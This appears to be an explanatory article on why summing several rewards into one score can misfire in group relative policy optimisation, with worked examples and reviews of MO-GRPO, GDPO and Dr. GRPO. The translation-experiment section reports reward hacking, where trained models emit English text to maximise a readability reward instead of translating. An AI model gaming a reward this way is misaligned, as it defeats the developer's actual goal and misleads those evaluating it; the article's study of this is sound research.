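# Why adding several rewards into one score can fail in group-relative policy optimisation

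## How does GRPO turn several rewards into one update?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek later used it to train its R1 reasoning models. For each prompt, GRPO samples several responses from the model, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

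The GRPO formula takes one score per response. Developers usually want a response to meet several criteria, such as having a correct answer, a format that a program can parse, a sensible length and no harmful content. So they score each criterion separately and add the scores before applying GRPO. Some of the known problems with training on several rewards come from this addition, and others come from the arithmetic just after it.

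### Policies, rollouts, rewards and advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model. A reward is a number assigned to a rollout, and it may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts human preferences.

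Training changes the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable. The simplest method increases the probability of every sampled rollout in proportion to its reward. This works on average, but it is noisy. If all rewards on a prompt lie between 8 and 10, every sampled rollout gets a strong push upwards, and the bad ones get only a little less than the good ones. The update then depends much more on which rollouts happened to be sampled than on the differences in their quality.

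Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward expected on the prompt, reduces the noise in the update. The reward minus this baseline is the advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and its strength depends on the size of the advantage. The baseline does not change the average direction of the update, as long as it does not depend on the chosen token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so a push of equal strength on whichever token is chosen cancels out on average.

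Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses a second network called a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from the response so far. *DeepSeekMath* raises two objections to the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token, while a language model usually gets its reward only at the last one.

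GRPO does not use a value model. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16. The baseline includes each rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies the difference between that reward and the average of the others by (G−1)/G, which is the same for every rollout in the group.

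### The advantage formula and the clipped objective

Write $R_1, \dots, R_G$ for the rewards of the G rollouts. The advantage of rollout j is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The numerator is the comparison with the group. The denominator, the group's standard deviation, rescales the result, so that the advantages have the same spread whether the rewards ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. If all G rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the rewards from that prompt contribute nothing to the update. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

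The standard deviation in this formula is computed in different ways. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, with divisor G−1, while *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses divisor G. In a group of four, using G makes every advantage about 15% larger but doesn't change the signs or ranking of the advantages.

The advantages then go into an objective that training tries to make as large as possible. Token t of rollout j contributes

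$$J_{j,t} = \min\big[\rho_{j,t}A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_j\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over each rollout's $|o_j|$ tokens, then averages the results over the G rollouts. The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ is the probability the current policy gives to token t divided by the probability the policy gave it when generating the rollout, so it starts at 1. Training increases the objective by raising this ratio for tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowering it for tokens in rollouts with negative advantages.

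The clip, which GRPO inherits from PPO, limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* uses ε = 0.2. At that setting, if a token started with a probability of 10%, the objective stops growing once the probability rises above 12% for a positive advantage, or falls below 8% for a negative one. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the update can still correct a token that has moved the wrong way, such as one with a positive advantage whose probability has halved. Developers choose very different values of ε. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* it was 10, which puts the ceiling at an elevenfold increase and the floor below zero, so decreases are never clipped. The DeepSeek team found that lower values could cut off the gradient for a significant number of tokens.

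The last term penalises the policy as its probabilities drift from those of a reference model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this drift, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers leave this term out.

Unlike the ratio, the advantage has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

### Adding the rewards

Suppose a developer has M reward components, $r_1$ to $r_M$, and gives them weights $w_1$ to $w_M$. The usual step is to form a total for each rollout,

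$$R_j = w_1 r_{1,j} + w_2 r_{2,j} + \dots + w_M r_{M,j}$$

and put it into the advantage formula as if it had been a single reward all along. Turning a list of rewards into one number is scalarisation, and a weighted sum is its linear form. GRPO on such a total may go by the name of plain-sum GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe it as the strategy that existing work generally adopts.

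The best-known example of adding rewards together is DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave equal weight to an accuracy reward, for a correct final answer, and a format reward, for putting the reasoning between designated tags. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so in training R1 the team added a third reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but that the team kept it because people prefer readable text.

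A later stage of R1's training also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, though less directly than the formula for that stage suggests. DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset and scored the responses with that dataset's reward model, so no response had helpfulness and harmlessness scores added together.

Recipes from 2026 follow the same pattern with different numbers. For mathematics, *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* gives 0.67 for a correct answer and 0.33 for the prescribed format, with groups of eight rollouts. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) trains a model to recognise emotions in multimodal data. Its reward has six components, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: accuracy with weight 4, two kinds of evidence check with weight 2 each, citation of hypotheses with weight 1, and two format rewards with weight 0.5 each. These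 weights come from a coarse grid search on validation data. Although accuracy has the largest weight, a rollout that scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on every other component would still get 6 of the 10 available points.

The point values of the rewards can also act as weights. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) describes its rewards as summed without additional weighting, but its code gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for perfect formatting and 0.5 for any integer in the answer field. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists 1.0 for code that passes all its tests and four other components (non-trivial code, tags, syntax and the presence of reasoning) that total 2.1.

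The raw rewards are usually added together, but there are exceptions. *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in many languages, gives a reward of 1 only if the language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. *What to Edit Next* (2026), on suggesting follow-up edits to images, normalises each of five rewards within the group before adding them.

### Four rollouts, worked through

Suppose a prompt has four rollouts and two equally weighted rewards, correctness and format, as in R1-Zero. Each reward is either 0 or 1, and the four rollouts cover every combination.

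| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct, well formatted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 2: correct, badly formatted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: wrong, well formatted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.22 |

The mean total is 1. The sample standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/3), or about 0.82. Dividing 1 by 0.82 gives the 1.22 in the last column.

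The update makes rollout 1 more likely and rollout 4 less likely, as it should, but rollouts 2 and 3 contribute nothing to it. Rollout 2 solved the problem but omitted the tags, and rollout 3 included the tags but gave a wrong answer. Each was half a point above the group's average on one reward and half a point below on the other, so both contained useful information. Adding the rewards cancels these differences and gives both rollouts an advantage of zero, the same as a rollout that was exactly average on both rewards.

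Unequal weights break the tie. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* weights correctness at 0.67 and format at 0.33, which gives the same four rollouts advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The correct but badly formatted answer now has a positive advantage of 0.39. Every token in it gets that same advantage, so the update reinforces both the reasoning and the omission of the tags.

### Before or after adding

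GRPO subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, and a developer with several rewards could do either of these to each reward separately, before adding, or to the total afterwards. For the subtraction the order makes no difference. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\big(r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)\big)$$

In the example, rollout 2 is 0.5 above the mean on correctness and 0.5 below it on format. These differences add up to 0, as in the table.

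The variance of a total is the sum of the weighted rewards' variances plus terms for how the rewards move together. The standard deviation is the square root of that variance, so standard deviations do not simply add. In the example, each of the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.58, but the total's is 0.82, less than their sum of about 1.15. Plain-sum GRPO divides every reward's contribution by the total's standard deviation, while separate normalisation divides each reward by its own. Separate normalisation therefore in effect replaces the weight $w_i$ with $w_i/\mathrm{std}(r_i)$, recalculated for each group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) present the two formulas side by side in *MO-GRPO*.

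With these four rollouts, the choice makes little difference because both rewards vary equally. Separate normalisation gives 1.73, 0, 0 and −1.73, the same pattern on a larger scale. If rollout 4 were also well formatted but still wrong, plain-sum GRPO would give 1.5 to rollout 1 and −0.5 to each of the others, while separate normalisation would give 1.37, −0.63, −0.37 and −0.37. Bad formatting would be rarer in the group and so count for more, which would rank the correct answer without tags below the two wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer wanted.

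A developer can also drop the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues did so in a variant they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", which keeps only the numerator $R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)$. They were concerned with how the division weights different questions, not with multiple rewards. When a question is so easy or so hard that nearly all rollouts get the same reward, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it inflates the question's influence. With eight rollouts and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the division multiplies the deviations by 2.8 for a question that one rollout solves and by 1.9 for a question that four solve. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length, $1/|o_j|$, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers and so favours them over short ones.

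One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited response length and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. The only reward was for a correct final answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how Dr. GRPO handles several rewards. The formulas show, however, that within one group the advantages of plain-sum GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a common factor, the group's standard deviation. Dropping the division by that factor therefore cannot by itself change how correctness trades off against format within the group. In the table, Dr. GRPO's advantages are the values in the second-to-last column: 1, 0, 0 and −1. The two responses with zero advantage under GRPO still have zero advantage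 under Dr. GRPO.

### Three different things to blame

Those zeros follow from the developer's choice of weights rather than from a flaw in GRPO. Giving correctness and format equal weight makes a correct answer without tags exactly as good as a wrong answer with them. If the developer meant something else, a better estimate of the same goal will not help, because the goal itself is wrong. Different weights might help, or no weighted sum may be able to express the developer's real preferences, for instance that format is worth nothing until the answer is right.

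Even if the weighted sum is exactly what the developer wants, GRPO may still estimate the update badly. It uses only a few rollouts and divides by a standard deviation that varies between prompts, so the same difference in total reward can produce a large update on one prompt and a small one on another. Dr. GRPO addresses a fault of this kind, and one can evaluate it without judging the weights.

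Even if the goal and the estimate are both fine, one number per response can still be too little. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related training methods, lists among GRPO's limitations that a single score for a whole sequence makes it extremely hard to tell which tokens earned it. The problem is worse with several rewards, because a single score discards what developers often know about which tokens each reward concerns. Format concerns the tags, and correctness concerns the reasoning and the answer. In DeepSeekMath, a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step did better on two benchmarks than the version with one score per response. For rollout 2 in the table, the ideal update would strengthen the reasoning and weaken the bad layout, but no choice of weights or divisor can do both while $A_j$ is the same for every token in the response.

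## Why does the reward that varies most take over?

In plain-sum GRPO, a rollout's advantage depends on how far its total reward is from the group's average. Each reward can separate the totals only by as much as its own scores differ between rollouts. If the accuracy scores in a group range from 0.60 to 0.70 and the readability scores from 0.2 to 0.9, readability mostly determines which totals are high, even with equal weights. Ichihara and colleagues expressed this effect as a formula and tested a remedy.

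### From spread to influence

They measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage across responses to the same prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the advantage increases linearly with the reward, and 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

Let each $r_i$ already include its weight, let $\sigma_i$ be its standard deviation, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the total R. The advantage is A = (R − mean(R))/σ. Subtracting a constant does not affect a covariance, and the covariance of $r_i$ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each term, including its covariance with itself, which is its variance. So

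$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\sigma} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so only $\sigma_i$ remains to divide by:

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

This is Theorem 1 of *MO-GRPO*. It assumes an unlimited number of rollouts, but the same formula holds in a finite group with that group's own variances and covariances.

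For uncorrelated rewards, $X_i$ is zero and the correlation is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. The paper's example has two independent rewards, both with mean 1, whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. Their variances add up to 26, so $\sigma$ is 5.10 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these gives each reward's share of the advantage's variance, 4% and 96%, so a fivefold difference in standard deviation becomes a 25-fold difference in share. Dr. GRPO gives the same correlations, because rescaling the advantage does not change them.

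If the rewards conflict, training may push the less variable one down instead of merely neglecting it. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the numerator for the first reward is negative when the correlation between the two is below −0.2. Responses with a high advantage then tend to score worse than average on that reward.

### Only differences within a group count

GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same prompt. If every rollout in a group gets the same score on one reward, that reward adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting the mean removes it. A reward can therefore vary widely across a dataset and still have no influence, if it never varies between responses to the same prompt. Its influence can also differ from prompt to prompt, and it changes as the model learns.

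A reward of 0 or 1 often gives every rollout in a group the same score. If each rollout earns the reward with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both scores with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula for training on a single reward. Once a model formats 99% of its responses correctly, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a formatting mistake. In the other 92%, the format reward has no effect, whatever its weight.

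In a group of eight, a 0-or-1 reward that varies has a sample standard deviation between 0.35 and 0.53. Two such rewards with equal weights therefore can't differ enough in spread for one to dominate as the second reward does in the example above. The extreme cases come from continuous scores on different scales. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) work through a group of four rollouts in which one of three rewards supplies 91.1% of the total's variance. Applying Theorem 1 to their figures gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.98 for that reward and 0.31 for each of the other two.

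Their own method keeps the numerator of plain-sum GRPO, to preserve the weights the developer chose, and changes only the divisor. Like Dr. GRPO, it changes how strongly each prompt counts, but the large reward is still just as dominant within the group.

### Giving every reward the same spread

The remedy Ichihara and colleagues propose is separate normalisation, with equal weights:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

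In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues also normalise each reward before adding them, but they do so because summing the raw rewards can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

Every term now has variance 1. For M uncorrelated rewards the sum has variance M, and its covariance with each normalised reward is 1, so each reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{M}$ with the advantage. That is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three, however different their original spreads. Theorem 2 covers correlated rewards as well:

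$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{M + Y}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of $Z_i$ over all rewards. With two rewards, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the same number, so both rewards always have equal influence, but with three or more their influence can differ. In the group from *CorrGRPO*, the two small rewards have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and only 0.11 with the large one. Separate normalisation would raise their correlations with the advantage from 0.31 to 0.90 and lower the large reward's from 0.98 to 0.53. Because the two small rewards measure nearly the same thing, each would then have more influence on the advantage than the large one. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that positively correlated rewards raise each other's weight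 in a sum of separately normalised rewards.

Separate normalisation also makes the units of a reward irrelevant. If a developer replaces $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive, the standard deviation and each deviation from the mean are multiplied by $a$, which cancels. A plain sum does depend on the units. Suppose one translation scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for readability, and another scores 0.6 for both. The first has the higher total, 1.3 against 1.2. If the developer marks readability out of 100 instead, the totals become 40.9 and 60.6, so the second translation now ranks higher.

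The same property removes any priorities built into the point values. Giving 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for its format does not give correctness more weight under separate normalisation, because the division cancels the factor of two. Weights meant to set priorities therefore have to be applied after the division.

### The bandit experiment

Ichihara and colleagues first tested the method on a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the 50 arms had a true mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each arm gave three rewards, made by adding noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 to its mean. The team also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, which made the two negatively correlated. The policy was a small neural network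 that sampled eight arms at a time, and the team ran each method for 5,000 steps with each of five random seeds.

Separate normalisation found a better policy sooner than GRPO or Dr. GRPO, which learnt the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. However, the experiment's design favours this result, because all three rewards rank the arms in the same order on average, so there is no real trade-off, and nearly all the extra variance in the first reward is noise. If the policy picks arms at random and the groups are large, the advantage correlates with an arm's true mean at about 0.30 under plain-sum GRPO and about 0.91 under separate normalisation. The experiment shows that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation helps when the reward that varies most is also the least reliable, which a developer cannot assume in general.

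### Translation into Japanese and Chinese

In the translation experiments, the two rewards conflict. The team trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, using data from the annual WMT translation competitions. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned metric of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. On the 2024 test set, the standard deviation of Llama's readability scores was between 0.16 and 0.23, depending on the type of text, while that of its BLEURT scores was between 0.05 and 0.09. These figures measure variation across different sentences rather than across responses to one prompt, but in the training curves for Sarashina, a Japanese model, readability also varied more than BLEURT throughout.

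Plain-sum GRPO raised Llama's readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but its BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and some outputs were no longer in Japanese. When prompted for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology, the model produced a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, Llama's readability rose only to 0.69 and its BLEURT to 0.66. Sarashina's readability rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and its BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.69, close to the 0.70 it reached after training on BLEURT alone.

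For Chinese, the team replaced jReadability with TRank, a measure of reading difficulty that works in many languages, and rewarded low difficulty. TRank's standard deviation on Llama's translations was more than ten times BLEURT's in most types of text. A model can do well on both training rewards and still translate badly, so the team also had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' translations with the original models', considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

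| Task and model | Plain-sum GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Separate normalisation did better in all five cases. The paper lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, but a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain differences of 30 percentage points or more for Llama. An obvious cause is that 68.7% of Llama's Chinese translations were not in Chinese under plain-sum GRPO, compared with 14.7% for the original model and 5.6% with separate normalisation.

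That suggests a second cause besides the variance, which is that the readability score rewards text in the wrong language. The team added a large penalty for output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. Under plain-sum GRPO, the share of non-Chinese output then fell to 1.2% and the win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. Separate normalisation reached 74.0% with the same penalty. Closing the loophole therefore recovered almost all of the benefit of normalisation, leaving a gap of 2.5 percentage points. Normalisation is still useful when the developer does not yet know where the loophole is.

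Another control separates the effect of scaling the rewards from the effect of recalculating the scale in every group. The team estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on the 2021 data, and kept them fixed during training, which in effect gives a weighted sum with better weights. This also avoided the reward hacking, and did only slightly worse than separate normalisation. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising by group, but they warn that fixed values may suit one type of text and not another. For example, Llama's average readability on the 2024 test set was 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media posts.

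Larger groups did not help plain-sum GRPO. As the group size grew from two to six, Sarashina's readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while both barely changed under separate normalisation. This fits the theorem, in which the imbalance remains even with unlimited rollouts. Results for larger models were mixed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy under plain-sum GRPO (0.59 to 0.57) and gained it under separate normalisation (0.62), but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced more readable text under plain-sum GRPO with no loss of accuracy. A dominant reward does harm only if the model can raise it at the expense of the others.

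### When both rewards stay where they were

The third experiment was on following general instructions and used the AlpacaFarm dataset. One reward came from a reward model that predicts how good a response is and tends to prefer long ones. The other gave full marks to responses whose length was within 10% of a reference text's, and lower marks as the difference grew.

Plain-sum GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Dr. GRPO moved both scores further, to 6.24 and 0.34. With separate normalisation, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Llama showed the same pattern. Its quality score rose from 5.26 to 5.56 under plain-sum GRPO and to 5.90 under Dr. GRPO, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37 and 0.34. With separate normalisation, Llama scored 5.28 for quality and 0.42 for length.

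Ichihara and colleagues count this as a success because they argue that a model should stay close to where it started when two important rewards conflict. But a training run that leaves both scores almost unchanged has achieved very little. A developer who cares much more about quality than about length might prefer the Dr. GRPO model, unless its higher score only reflects longer answers. The experiment measured only the two training rewards, so its results cannot show whether that is the case.

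### Noise, signal and priorities

High variance can also help training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward barely separates a model's likely responses, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. Multiplying a reward by c multiplies its variance by c², so they put rewards on a common scale before comparing them. After this rescaling, a reward that varies widely within a group may be the one the model can learn most from at that point. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, therefore give high-variance rewards more weight, the opposite of what Ichihara and colleagues do.

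A small spread may be only noise, and dividing by it amplifies that noise. Suppose four rollouts score 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 on one reward and 0, 1, 0 and 1 on another. After separate normalisation, both sets of scores become −0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and 0.87. If the first reward comes from a model accurate only to within 0.05, its differences are meaningless, yet they count as much as the difference between right and wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this effect for the total reward in ordinary GRPO. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards. Separate normalisation repeats the division for every reward, so one unreliable reward is enough to cause the problem.

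The standard deviation doesn't show which of these cases applies. To find out, a developer could score the same responses twice, or check a sample by hand, and see whether the same differences appear.

Theorem 1 is also narrower than a claim about what the model eventually learns, because noise unrelated to the response can dominate the advantage in every group and still largely average out over many updates. Olaleye and colleagues work out the average direction of the update, treating the means and standard deviations as constants. In this calculation, adding the raw rewards follows the developer's stated weights, while separate normalisation follows the rescaled weights $w_i/\sigma_i$. If the developer chose a scale on which a 0.1 gain in readability is worth a 0.1 gain in accuracy, plain-sum GRPO optimises for the right goal and separate normalisation changes it. Few developers choose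 their scales so carefully, especially when they take both scores from existing tools, as in the translation experiments.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reward equal influence can be a bad default when some rewards matter more than others, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable. They suggest weighting the rewards after normalisation but leave the choice of weights to future work. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *DECOMPOSER*, had to choose weights when they trained a model to turn note sequences into readable music programs. They normalised each reward separately because high-variance rewards can dominate a plain sum, then gave faithfulness to the notes a weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0.5. Higher readability weights made the programs easier to read but less faithful to the music.

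## Does adding first give different outcomes the same score?

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that the ties created by adding rewards first leave the model less to learn from. They released *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) in January 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The method normalises each reward separately, adds the weighted results, and then normalises those sums across the whole training batch.

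### The two-rollout example

The argument starts with the smallest possible group, two rollouts that each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. The table shows the second rollout's advantage without the batch step. The first rollout's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

| First rollout's rewards | Second rollout's rewards | Totals | Plain-sum GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
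| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain-sum GRPO gives the same advantages whether two rollouts have totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. NVIDIA's project page, *DLER GDPO*, argues that totals of 0 and 2 should produce a stronger signal than 0 and 1, because the better rollout has satisfied both rewards. Separate normalisation makes the advantages twice as large for 0 and 2 as for 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also count the different sets of advantages each method can produce. In this example, plain-sum GRPO produces two and separate normalisation produces three, and the gap widens as the group grows or the developer adds rewards.

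This particular loss comes from dividing by the total's standard deviation, though, not from adding the rewards. In a group of two, that division gives any unequal totals advantages of ±0.71, so a single reward worth 0, 1 or 2 points would lose the same information. Dr. GRPO, which still adds the rewards but skips the division, gives advantages twice as large for totals of 0 and 2 as for totals of 0 and 1.

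Adding the rewards hides a real difference between two responses when both totals are 1. The ICML paper's lay summary gives the example of an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one, which "can collapse to identical scores". But if those two responses make up the whole group, separate normalisation also gives each of them zero.

### What the batch step does

Let $A_j$ be a rollout's sum of normalised rewards. GDPO's final advantage is

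$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{A_j - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

The values of $A_j$ average to zero within every group, so they also average to zero over the batch if every rollout counts equally, and subtracting the batch mean then changes nothing. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation keeps the typical size of the advantages steady however many rewards there are. Without it, going from two uncorrelated normalised rewards to eight would double the typical advantage, because the sum of M such rewards has a standard deviation of √M.

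This step divides the whole batch by the same number, so it keeps the difference between ±0.71 and ±1.41 that plain-sum GRPO removes. It also cannot break a tie or change how one reward trades off against another. Hu and colleagues show that changing this divisor multiplies all of GDPO's reward gradients by a common factor, which changes the size of the update and its balance with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. But Liu and colleagues found that some training runs failed to converge without this step.

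### The general proof

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a version of the collapse argument for continuous rewards. The team trains models to describe images, with separate rewards for precision (the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something visible), recall (how much of a reference caption it covers) and linguistic quality.

The proof holds every rollout in the group fixed except the first. The other totals are then constants, so the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on the first rollout's total, $R_1$. Its advantage is therefore some function of $R_1$ alone:

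$$A_1 = f(R_1) = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i r_{i,1}\Big)$$

Any two lists of rewards with the same weighted total must get the same advantage. With two rewards, such lists lie on a straight line, and with three they lie on a plane. Under separate normalisation, the mean and standard deviation of each reward depend only on that reward's own scores, so

$$A_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i f_i(r_{i,1})$$

where each $f_i$ is a different function. Moving along the line or plane of equal totals now generally changes the advantage.

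The proof does not establish how large the change is or whether it goes in a useful direction. Ye and colleagues illustrate the effect with two fixed rollouts that score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), and a third that scores either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), which both total 1.0. Plain-sum GRPO gives the third rollout −0.58 in both cases. Separate normalisation gives it −0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, which is only a small difference.

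The more striking difference in this example is the size of the advantages. The three totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00, and plain-sum GRPO turns the 0.05 gap into advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. When rewards conflict, their totals can be close even though the individual rewards vary a lot. Dividing by the small standard deviation of the totals then magnifies the remaining difference. Dr. GRPO also avoids this magnification.

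### When equal sums should tie

If the weighted sum is exactly what the developer wants, these ties are correct. Any method that follows a weighted sum must treat outcomes with equal sums as equally good.

A count of distinct advantages also does not measure accuracy. Adding a small random number to each advantage would make nearly all of them distinct without improving anything. A better test is how closely the update from a few rollouts matches the one the developer would get from an unlimited number.

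If the developer does not want to maximise the weighted sum, normalising each reward separately changes the goal, but how it changes depends on which other rollouts are in the group.

### Ties that remain, and new ones

In one example, the January 2026 version of the paper wrongly says that separate normalisation distinguishes three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. All three totals are 1, so plain-sum GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. The separately normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) on the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) on the second, so they also add up to zero for every rollout.

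This is no accident of the numbers. If two rewards always add up to the same total, then $r_2 = c - r_1$ for some constant c. The second reward has the same standard deviation as the first and the opposite deviations from the mean, so with equal weights the two cancel exactly. To separate rollouts in a group where all the totals are equal, there must be at least three rewards. Take four rollouts with these scores:

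| Rollout | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total | Plain-sum GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

Rollouts 3 and 4 score higher because fewer rollouts in the group earned the rewards they did. A developer who weighted the three rewards equally did not choose to make rarer ones count for more.

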